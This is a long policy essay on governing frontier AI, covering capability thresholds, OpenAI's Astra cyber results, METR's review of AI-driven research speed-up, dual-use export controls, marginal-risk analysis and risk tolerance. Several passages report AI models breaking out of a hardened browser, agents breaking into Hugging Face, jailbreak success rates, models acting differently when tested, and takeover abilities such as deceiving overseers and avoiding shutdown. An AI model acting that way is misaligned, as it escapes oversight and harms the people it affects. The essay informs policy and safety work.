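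The companies disagree more about what else belongs on the list. Google DeepMind includes harmful manipulation, but OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework and deals with it through its usage rules. OpenAI's selection criteria may partly explain such differences. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that a danger qualifies only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. Requiring dangers to be measurable makes sense for a policy that relies on tests, but it can exclude a danger, even a large one, because nobody knows how to measure it. OpenAI puts some of these dangers, such as models copying themselves and surviving on their own, in a separate group for further research.

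### The December 2025 assessment of company policies

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored all twelve published policies against 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The criteria are demanding for such a young industry, but a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

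Companies received some of their lowest marks for the thresholds themselves. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition. Most scored near zero on looking for risks not yet identified, so their policies could work well for the listed dangers and still miss a new one. Many also wrote that they "may consider" pausing or would act "as appropriate", so outsiders can't predict what they would do.

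The scores apply to the companies' written policies, and a company can behave better or worse than its policy requires. The assessment also checked only whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. But legislators have begun to rely on these documents. SB 53 penalises a large developer for breaking its own published policy, and a court would have trouble deciding whether a company had broken a promise to act "as appropriate".

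### The thresholds that models crossed in 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cyber capability. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out the next level, Critical, for Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September, about seven months after the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, that Astra had reached that level.

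OpenAI used several kinds of evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and found and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. Finally, in tests run by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

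Even this evidence left room for judgment, because the threshold refers to "many" critical systems and the expert exercises that OpenAI describes covered two. OpenAI chose the cautious reading, but a developer that wanted to avoid the label could have pointed to the word "many" and asked for more tests.

It was harder to judge whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate than whether Astra had crossed the capability threshold. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests that used jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of succeeding, an attacker would have about an even chance of getting through at least once in eight attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also uses filters, monitoring and limits on access to the strongest cyber features. But OpenAI requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the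 risk, without setting a figure that outsiders could check.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 version, had already pointed out that OpenAI had not said how it would respond to Critical capabilities. When the first model with such capabilities appeared, the company had to work out many of the details during development. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and held back some large training runs. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI then began to rewrite the framework, much of which dates from 2023. The framework will need a further cyber level, because a much stronger successor to Astra would otherwise get the same label. A developer that has signed the EU's code of practice would have to add one anyway, because the code requires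 a tier that the model hasn't reached.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, also found rapid progress. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), it reported that a model had completed a simulated 32-step attack in 6 of 10 runs. Ten runs are enough to show that the model can complete the attack, but too few to show how reliably. The 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 26% to 88%. If a threshold required success in half of all runs, this result would not settle whether the model had passed it.

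Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) reported that the model had reached one of the company's weapons thresholds but not the next. A result like this is easier to act on than a single yes or no, because the developer can apply the safeguards for the first threshold while preparing those for the second.

### Research speed as a test for transformative AI

"Transformative" makes a poor threshold because it describes an effect on society, but Anthropic has made part of the idea measurable. Its Responsible Scaling Policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which amounts to a sustained doubling of the speed of AI research. If AI helps research move that fast, capabilities that would have taken two years to develop arrive in one, and society has half as long to prepare for them.

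METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the first detailed outside attempt to check such a threshold. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on models, compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It also concluded that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration, and that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Staff still used AI mainly as an assistant. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) cite several of the report's estimates, which vary by method.

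| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's overall range, allowing for other uncertainties | 1.3 to 3 times |
| Different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's earlier figure, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
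| Employees' informal estimates of their own productivity | Up to 12 times |

METR considered the employees' answers very weak evidence, partly because one person can work much faster without speeding up the whole company. The other figures leave it unclear whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. The main estimate is just below 2, and its interval extends well above and below 2. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty. If the threshold counts only AI's contribution, adding 80% of the extra 0.9 to the baseline of 1 gives a speed-up of roughly 1.7. The comparison period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent speed-up look larger.

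Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless thinks Anthropic seems to have crossed the threshold already, according to remarks the blogger thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In a post in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised a report on where Anthropic stands relative to its own policy.

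A sustained doubling is also slow to confirm. If "sustained" means six months, a developer working at double speed will have made a year's progress before it can be sure. A warning level of 1.5 times normal speed would help. By thezvi's account, the Opus 5.5 system card had already put the speed-up at 1.5 or more about six weeks before METR reported. With that warning level, the measure could be useful in time, but only if the developer includes its unreleased models, because the public ones lag behind.

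Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a rule that wouldn't depend on measuring the speed-up. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*, developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic has started with a voluntary 14-day wait. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. At that rate, a wait of 60 to 90 days could hold back each model until its successor was nearly ready, while 14 days would make much less difference. Regulators would still have to define "significantly more capable", but they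 could check whether a model met that definition before the wait began.

### The definition in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to stop AI development before it reaches superintelligence. Their bill summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, counts a system as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to do so. A system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

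The first definition could apply much too early. Depending on what counts as a broad range, it might cover a model that matches people on law, medicine and programming exams but can't run a small business. The summary doesn't name the domains or say which people to compare the model with. To make the definition testable, an agency might choose 100 occupations, compare the model with a typical professional in each, and set the threshold at matching them in 80, with a warning at 50. Those numbers would be arbitrary, but developers would know when they were approaching the threshold.

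Nobody can safely test whether a model meets the second definition by letting it attempt a takeover. Evaluators could instead test for abilities that a takeover would require, such as hacking, deceiving overseers, avoiding shutdown and carrying out long plans. Experts would then have to judge whether these abilities together were enough for a takeover, and they would probably disagree until it was too late for their judgment to be useful.

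Timing is an even greater problem because the bill bans developing such a system as well as deploying it. Developers learn what a model can do only after some training, so they could break the ban before testing showed that they had. People who break it could face up to 20 years in prison. The sponsors would address this by pausing advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set rules and begun reviewing models. The pause wouldn't require anyone to recognise superintelligence in advance, although somebody would need to decide which development is "advanced". The agency would then monitor frontier systems throughout their lives, and could supervise the removal of dangerous abilities or the destruction of a system.

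The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that Sanders introduced the bill on 3 September, but Forkast described it as forthcoming, with no bill number or committee.

### Why a test result can mislead

A test can give the wrong answer even when the threshold is clear. ExploitBench shows one way this happens. Once a model scores 100%, the test can't distinguish it from a model that is ten times better. The evaluators then quickly need harder tasks. Twenty new flaws may be enough to compare two models, but the next model may solve them all.

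OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes shared capability thresholds for the industry that would use perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and models would take longer to reach a perfect score on it. A lower figure is better. If a model gave the three words that actually came next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity would be 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words.

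Perplexity would work best as an early indicator of general ability, since it doesn't show whether a model can attack a hospital. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Training compute doesn't capture those gains either. Outsiders also can't verify the values OpenAI has published, which come from its internal code.

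Tests can also understate what a model can do if evaluators give it too little time, the wrong tools or too few attempts. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of twenty will usually fail a single-attempt test, but an attacker who makes fifty independent attempts has a 92% chance of at least one success. Only seven of the twelve policies in *Common Elements* commit the company to drawing out a model's full abilities. Doing so also carries risks. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for this purpose when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested, so a test that finds no dangerous capability is weaker evidence than one that finds it.

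These problems explain why developers often conclude that they "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability. Acting on such a finding is usually right. Suppose a delay to add safeguards costs $200 million, and releasing a dangerous model without them would cause $10 billion of damage on average. The delay is then worthwhile if there is more than a 2% chance that the model is dangerous. OpenAI restricted work on Astra 25 days before it confirmed the Critical level, which fits this reasoning.

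But if no test can reduce the doubt below 2%, every new model will count as dangerous and the threshold will no longer distinguish between models. OpenAI came close to this when it said it would plan as though each new model could reach its High capability level in cybersecurity. A rule should therefore let a "cannot rule out" finding trigger temporary precautions, and set a date by which the developer must either produce better evidence or keep the precautions in place.

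Finally, developers mostly choose the thresholds, run the tests and interpret the results themselves, and a strict interpretation can stop them from launching a product. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve companies zero for internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was also zero.

METR's work at Anthropic shows both the value and the limits of outside review. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable concern, but the redactions mean that the public has to trust METR's judgement on whether AI research is speeding up dangerously.

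A government could examine such evidence in confidence. Amodei now wants mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he would also block models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. The National Security Agency already makes one such judgement instead of developers, using a classified benchmark to identify covered frontier models. A secret test is harder for developers to train for, but independent researchers can't check whether it is any good.

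## Judging dual-use potential

A capability test shows what a model can do, but most abilities are dual-use, meaning they have both good and bad uses. A model that finds flaws in hospital software can help an engineer repair them or a gang exploit them. The dual-use label alone is therefore not enough reason for stronger controls.

Dual-use potential is hard to judge because people can misuse almost any useful technology. They can make bombs with fertiliser and use delivery drones to carry them. *When All Research Is Dual Use*, in Issues in Science and Technology, takes the same view of science as a whole. Careful definitions don't help much. *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, quotes a National Academy of Sciences report on biology that applies the term to technologies people can use for human betterment or misuse for bioterrorism. Analysts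 in Maryland also include research that causes harm by accident. Both definitions would cover a large part of modern biology.

A government therefore needs further criteria to decide which dual-use technologies need stronger controls. Officials who control exports of lasers, machine tools and chemicals have faced this problem for decades, and their criteria are a good starting point for AI. Those criteria work less well for model weights, the file of trained parameters needed to run a model.

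### The Wassenaar criteria

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states that coordinate their export controls on conventional weapons and dual-use goods. In its collected best-practice documents, the Wassenaar Arrangement (2018) begins with military importance. A dual-use item is a candidate for control if it is a major or key element in a country's ability to develop, produce, use or improve military capabilities. Members then consider four more points:

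- whether countries outside the group can already supply the item
- whether states can control its export effectively
- whether they can specify it clearly and objectively
- whether another export-control regime already covers it, in which case it normally stays off the list

The Wassenaar Arrangement has stricter tests for two shorter lists. An item on the Sensitive List must be directly related to advanced conventional military capabilities, and one on the Very Sensitive List must be essential to the most advanced of those capabilities. Members should leave general commercial components off the Sensitive List. These criteria date from between 1994 and 2005, and the Arrangement's *Control Lists* still provides them alongside the lists that members agreed in 2025.

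A military laser easily meets the criteria because officials can specify its power and wavelength, few countries make it, and customs officers can inspect shipments. Model weights are harder to judge, starting with their military importance. An army might use a general-purpose model to plan attacks or to translate routine paperwork, but only the first use makes the model a key element of military capability.

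A control on a closed model makes sense while no foreign or open-weight model can do the same things. Because foreign availability changes quickly, that lead may last only a few months, and afterwards the control mainly hurts the exporter.

Controlling the export is also difficult. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, is a two-terabyte file, which a ten-gigabit-per-second connection could send abroad in less than half an hour. For very sensitive goods, the Wassenaar Arrangement suggests recording the quantity and weight, checking the buyer and sometimes verifying the delivery. A buyer of model weights could pass such an inspection and keep a second copy elsewhere. Control is realistic only while the weights are stored on a few well-guarded servers, and it becomes impossible once the developer publishes them.

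Officials can write a clear rule based on training compute, but it can still cover the wrong models. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Stanford University and the Arc Institute used specialised biological models to design whole genomes, 16 of which became working viruses that kill bacteria. The article notes that a fairly small model can do such work if it has good biological data. A threshold of 10^26 operations would miss such a model.

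Other regimes offer little help. The Australia Group, for example, coordinates controls on materials and equipment for chemical and biological weapons, so it does not usually deal with general-purpose models.

These difficulties predate modern AI. In *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement*, Evans (2009) identifies three assumptions behind international export controls: that states know whom to direct the controls against, can control the transfer of technology, and can define the items to be controlled. The first two assumptions fail for open-weight models, because the developer doesn't know who downloads the weights and can't stop anyone from passing them on.

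Wassenaar members can also control items that aren't on any list. If an item is going to a country under an arms embargo and the authorities tell the exporter that it may be for military use, the exporter needs permission. This could stop a company from selling its model weights to an embargoed country's army, but it wouldn't stop anyone from downloading weights anonymously.

### Section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act

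In the United States, Section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (U.S. Code, 2021) requires the President to run a regular process for identifying "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. Officials must consider how far foreign countries have developed the technology, how export controls would affect its development in the United States, and how well the controls would limit its spread abroad. They must also give the public a chance to comment.

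Once a technology has been identified, the Commerce Department must establish suitable controls. At a minimum, it normally has to require a licence for exports to countries under an American embargo. The department doesn't have to require one, for example, when an American company sells a finished product that it generally offers to its customers.

Unlike the Wassenaar criteria, the second factor includes the damage a control may do to the country that imposes it. An American developer that wants to serve customers from a data centre in Brazil has to store its model's weights there. If a licence to export them takes six months and the developer releases a new model every four, its Brazilian customers would always be using an outdated one. A competitor without that restriction would gain, and the American company would have less money for research.

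The third factor exposes another weakness in export licensing for model weights. Developers of closed models seldom sell the weights and instead sell answers over the internet, so a foreign customer can use a model without its weights crossing a border. The customer can also save enough answers to train a smaller imitation, a method called distillation. Requiring a licence to export weights prevents neither, although it may stop a developer from handing the complete model to a foreign partner.

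The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, had trouble with the categories "emerging" and "foundational" and asked the public to help define them. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Ease Path to Export Controls on Critical Technologies* reports that BIS found that sorting technologies into the two groups had sometimes delayed controls. BIS now calls them all "Section 1758 technologies" and still applies the three factors. Its analysts also assess a technology's maturity, its supply chain, American leadership in the field and foreign availability, according to BIS's *Emerging Technology Division*. A legislature writing an AI law could likewise focus on the criteria, since even a perfect definition of "dual-use" would resolve very little.

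The law's process for international controls is also slow. The State Department must propose each identified technology to the relevant international regimes. If a regime hasn't added it after three years, American officials may decide whether to keep the control without international agreement. Three years is reasonable for a machine tool but a long time for AI. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold every year, the largest run will use 64 times as much compute by the end of that period.

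### Tucker's test of risk and governability

Jonathan Tucker, an American specialist in chemical and biological weapons, developed a broader test in *Innovation, Dual Use, and Security* (2012), a book he edited. He thought older assessments focused too much on materials and equipment, because dangerous technology increasingly consists of knowledge and skill. Michael Moodie reviewed the book in the Arms Control Association's *Managing the Security Risks of Emerging Technologies*.

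His test assesses the risk of misuse and governability, or how well rules could work. The risk of misuse depends on how accessible the technology is, how easy it is to misuse, how much harm could result and how soon. Governability depends on the technology's maturity, how many scientific disciplines it combines, whether it consists mainly of hardware or information, how fast it is advancing and how far it has spread internationally. Assessors rate each item high, medium or low.

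Tucker's contributors applied the test to 14 technologies. Only miniature devices for making chemicals rated high on both risk and governability, so the contributors recommended them as the top priority. Five other technologies, including the synthesis of viral genomes, had a mixture of high and medium ratings.

The table roughly rates model weights on the points where closed and open models differ most. It assumes two equally capable frontier models.

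| Point in Tucker's test | Closed weights | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Accessibility | Low for the weights, high for paid use of the model | High |
| Ease of misuse | Medium, since the developer can block or ban users | High, since users can remove the safeguards |
| Hardware or information | Information, but on servers the developer controls | Information that anyone can copy |
| International spread | Limited, unless someone steals the weights | Wide within hours |
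| Overall risk of misuse | Medium to high | High |
| Overall governability | Medium | Low after release |

The open model is riskier, but it gets a lower priority than a technology that is high in both risk and governability, because a government can do less about it. That makes sense for officials who have to divide a fixed budget among technologies they can't withdraw. The same reasoning would be a mistake before release, when the developer can still decide to keep the model closed. Governability is therefore a reason to assess the model early.

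Moodie also argued that the ratings are subjective, so another group of equally qualified experts might choose different priorities. He added that the test is built on the assumption that some people intend harm, and that it gives little guidance on which measures to choose. One of the book's historical cases shows why intent deserves more attention. British officials turned the insecticide Amiton into a nerve agent only through the deliberate work of a network of government and private organisations.

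The Amiton case suggests that a dangerous ability doesn't lead to misuse by itself, because somebody has to assemble the people and skills. But a capable model might supply missing skills, so an assessor should look closely at which people an attacker would still need with the model's help.

### Marginal risk

The most useful refinement of the dual-use idea is marginal risk, which leaves out whatever people could already do without the system. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for estimating it. Here they are with invented figures for an open-weight model that finds software flaws:

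1. Identify the threat and the attacker. A criminal gang with a modest budget uses the model to break into hospitals and demand ransoms.
2. Establish the existing risk. Gangs already break into 100 hospitals a year without the model.
3. Establish the existing defences. Good backups let 60% of those hospitals recover within a day, so 40 suffer serious disruption.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. Tests suggest that the model would raise the number of break-ins to 150. If 60% of those hospitals still recover quickly, 60 suffer serious disruption, which is 20 more than before.
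5. Ask how easily people could defend against it. Hospitals can use the same model to repair their own software, which would cut break-ins to 120 and serious cases to 48. The marginal risk is now 8 cases a year.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The estimate of 8 assumes that hospitals have enough staff to install the repairs. If none do, the figure goes back to 20.

The example shows why honest analysts can disagree. One who stops at the first step sees a frightening tool, one who stops at the fourth sees 20 additional serious cases, and one who completes all six might accept the release. Kapoor and colleagues examined seven earlier studies of misuse, each on a different danger, and found that six had left steps incomplete. They concluded that none of those six showed on its own that open models had increased the risk, not that the studies were wrong.

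The method can support release or count against it. For automated searches for software flaws, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low, because attackers already had similar tools and defenders could use AI too. They reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images of real people made without consent, because open models let non-experts produce such images of a chosen person, users can easily get around the safeguards, and victims have few good defences.

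Their judgement on software flaws depended on the stated assumptions that defenders would continue to have better tools than attackers and would invest in using them, and that the balance between the two wouldn't shift dramatically as models improved. Those assumptions looked safer in February 2024 than they do now. In 2026 OpenAI's Astra found and exploited two previously unknown flaws during a test, so anyone who wants to rely on the analysis for a model that strong would need to repeat it first.

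Several of the paper's 25 authors worked for organisations that release or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face. That is a reason to have someone outside those organisations fill in the six steps, though it doesn't invalidate them. The authors also admit that their method doesn't weigh risks against benefits and can't deal with dangers nobody has thought of.

As with capability thresholds, how much risk an open model adds also depends on the baseline. It may add a lot compared with a search engine but very little compared with a closed model whose safeguards are easy to bypass, although the closed model's developer can repair those safeguards later.

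### The NTIA report and American policy on open weights

President Biden's 2023 executive order asked the Commerce Department to study open-weight models. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published the resulting report in July 2024. The report used the marginal approach, comparing open models with closed ones and with other existing technologies.

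The NTIA concluded that the evidence was too weak either to justify restricting open weights at that time or to rule out restrictions permanently. It recommended that the government repeatedly collect evidence about models and their effects, evaluate it against indicators of danger, and act if the indicators showed a serious problem, possibly by restricting access to the weights of some future models.

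This approach handles uncertainty sensibly as long as the government notices the danger before a developer publishes the weights. If officials need four months to collect evidence and two to evaluate it, but a developer publishes a model one month after finishing it, the finding would arrive five months after publication. Early tests on closed models could provide the warning in time, because they show which abilities are likely to appear in open models later.

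American policy since then has followed the NTIA in holding back from restricting open weights, but has adopted less of its monitoring plan. After President Trump rescinded the order behind the report, his administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further than the NTIA by encouraging open-weight models. The plan also called for the government to evaluate frontier systems for security risks. Early access for the government remains voluntary under the June 2026 order, and the AI Kill Switch Act, as written, would not cover open-weight models.

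If officials change their minds about a closed model, they can still order its developer to suspend access, as the US government did with one of Anthropic's models. Such an order wouldn't stop people from using a model that thousands had already downloaded.

### What the laboratory trial found

Few marginal-risk estimates rest on direct evidence of what people can do with a model's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment to collect such evidence. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

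The researchers randomly assigned 153 participants to two groups. The 77 in one group could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the 76 in the other could use only the internet. The researchers switched off the models' safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Participants received safety training and a few hours' introduction to using language models, but no laboratory instruction. The staff who judged their results didn't know which group they were in.

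| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

AI made no detectable difference to the main result, and the gap in cell culture could also have been due to chance. Because so few people finished, the researchers later combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, or from a 26% reduction to a 162% increase.

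This rules out a very large effect for these novices and models, but it can't settle whether the models crossed a capability threshold. A developer might define "meaningful" help as a doubling of the success rate, for example, and a doubling is well inside the interval. The researchers calculated afterwards that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. They had expected far more people to succeed, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it.

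AI also seemed to help people get further before they failed. More participants in the AI group completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. However, participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because video shows hand movements better than text.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a very different result for computer-based work. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so many participants weren't getting the best available help. A large advantage on computer-based tasks evidently need not carry over to laboratory work, so a government that relied only on written tests might overestimate the danger.

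Treating the laboratory trial as permanent reassurance would be just as risky. It used models from mid-2025, and Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, analysed participants' conversations and found that those models often gave incorrect advice. This suggests that the models were part of the reason novices didn't do better, and the paper found that 2026 models are more accurate. Novices might still fail with more accurate advice, because they would also need manual skill. But nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their own results as a worst-case estimate.

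The trial tested novices, so it also can't show how much AI helps experts. A trained biologist might gain more from a model than a beginner does, because she can recognise wrong answers and ask better questions, or less, because she already knows the standard methods. This matters because OpenAI's higher biological threshold depends partly on how much a model helps experts.

The study also leaves out parts of a real attack. Participants had an equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or set anything up, so their success rates are higher than a lone attacker could expect. But a real attacker could take more than eight weeks and work with other people.

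### How attack and defence change the answer

Whether an ability makes the world more dangerous depends on who can use it sooner and better. In computer security, attackers have an advantage because they need only one flaw, while defenders have to worry about all of them. But defenders have better access to their own systems and can look for flaws before anyone attacks, so a model that finds flaws faster could help either side.

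Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in software that hospitals use, and engineers can repair 20 a day. If everyone gets the model at once, criminals can initially exploit all 1,000. If the engineers get it 30 days earlier, they can repair 600 first, leaving 400. With a 50-day head start, they could repair them all.

A model that is strong at hacking is equally dual-use whether or not defenders get it first, but the expected harm is much smaller if they do. This is why OpenAI and Anthropic have used restricted early access for such models.

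The head start helps less than calculated if hospitals are slow to install repairs. A published repair can also help criminals, who compare the old and new software to find the flaw and then attack hospitals that haven't updated. Selection is also unfair, because a large software company will probably be on the developer's list, while a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program may not be. A long delay or a short list leaves such people exposed for longer, but a broad list makes a leak more likely.

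Developers are trying similar arrangements in biology. OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences model, only to customers who pass a trusted-access review (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI research and product leads detail GPT-Rosalind capabilities and benchmarks*). The company added a biodefence programme in May 2026. According to Hindustan Times, the UK has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of government money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google DeepMind is considering providing trusted access to its models.

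A short head start helps defenders less in biology than in software. Engineers can repair a software flaw in a day, but scientists may need months or years to develop and test a vaccine, which manufacturers must then produce. Restricted access can still help if other defences are in place. RAND, a research organisation, recommends combining it with screening of the materials an attacker would need, detection of misuse, and the means to deter and respond to attacks.

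If a developer publishes a model's weights on the first day, defenders get no head start on attackers, but many small defenders get the model sooner than they would have under a restricted programme. A developer who wants both advantages can start with restricted access and publish the weights later, once defenders have had time to act.

### The export control on model weights

The United States briefly adopted an export control on model weights, which is a good test of the older criteria. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS announced the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Most of it dealt with chips, but it also required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allied countries were exempt for many transfers if they met security conditions.

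BIS considered foreign availability. It excluded open-weight models from its controls. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, because restricting its export would have achieved little when anyone could download a better model. The exemption would have expanded as open models improved, so exporters of older models wouldn't have needed licences forever.

The rule's specification had the usual strengths and weaknesses of a compute threshold. On 20 January, a week after the announcement, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that it said performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. R1's base model had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The standard formula puts its training compute at about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the American threshold. Developers could evidently build impressive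 models with far less compute than the threshold, and a foreign company could release them for free.

The ability to control exports is harder to assess. The rule applied to a handful of companies that already had commercial reasons to guard their weights, so officials could have supervised them. It would also have covered some weights that foreign developers produced with American chips. But it didn't stop foreign customers from using closed models over the internet, and requiring a licence doesn't prevent theft. The rule's security conditions might have achieved more than the licences.

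No international regime had a matching control, so the United States would have acted largely alone. American companies would have borne the cost, an effect that section 1758 requires officials to consider. BIS had also issued the framework as an interim final rule, publishing the text before taking comments.

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the framework and not enforce it, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. The Commerce Department said the framework would have held back American innovation, burdened companies, and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The complaint about status mainly concerned the limits on chips, so the withdrawal is weak evidence against controlling model weights. Because the licensing requirement never took effect, nobody knows how many transfers it would have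 stopped.

By these criteria, the case for such a control is narrow. It is strongest for a closed model well ahead of anything available for download, and the control should end when that lead disappears. Rules on protecting weights from theft are more broadly justified because they could also keep a model from people who would never have asked permission.

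## Setting a level of tolerable risk

An estimate of how much risk a model adds is of little use until someone decides how much risk is tolerable. A risk threshold sets that amount in advance, as a limit on the probability and size of harm. For example, it might allow a new model to raise the yearly chance of a deadly attack by at most 0.01 percentage points. Unlike a risk threshold, a capability threshold doesn't account for how many criminals obtain the model or how well their targets defend themselves.

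### How nuclear power and aviation set their limits

Regulators of dangerous industries have used risk thresholds for decades. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), collects several of them. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. At that rate, a fleet that flew 10 million hours a year would average one such failure a century.

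The British nuclear industry has two limits for the yearly risk of death that a plant poses to a member of the public. A risk above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. If the risk is between the two, the operator must make it "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a plant's risk is 1 in 100,000 and a new valve would cost £1 million and prevent £800,000 worth of harm. The operator would probably have to install it, since the cost is higher than the benefit but not grossly so. Critics call this principle vague and say it can stifle innovation.

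These limits treat all deaths alike, but many regulators worry more about accidents that kill a lot of people at once. They use a graph with the number of deaths on the horizontal axis and the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least that many people on the vertical axis. The regulator draws a downward-sloping line, because deadlier accidents have to be rarer, and a plant's risk must stay below it at every point. The line can be steep, as in the Dutch nuclear limit.

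| Deaths in one accident | Highest acceptable frequency | Deaths times yearly frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Once in 100,000 years | 0.0001 |
| 100 | Once in 10 million years | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 | Once in a billion years | 0.000001 |

An accident that kills ten times as many people has to be a hundred times rarer. If the regulator cared only about the average number of deaths, ten times rarer would be enough, and the last column would stay the same.

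A limit also depends on what it covers. American rocket launches used to have separate limits for debris, toxic gas and blast, each 30 in a million. Regulators replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which is about the same total. An AI limit that covered only biological attacks should likewise be lower than one that covered all kinds of catastrophe together. A limit on harm within 12 months would fit a company's business year, but might miss a weapon that takes three years to build.

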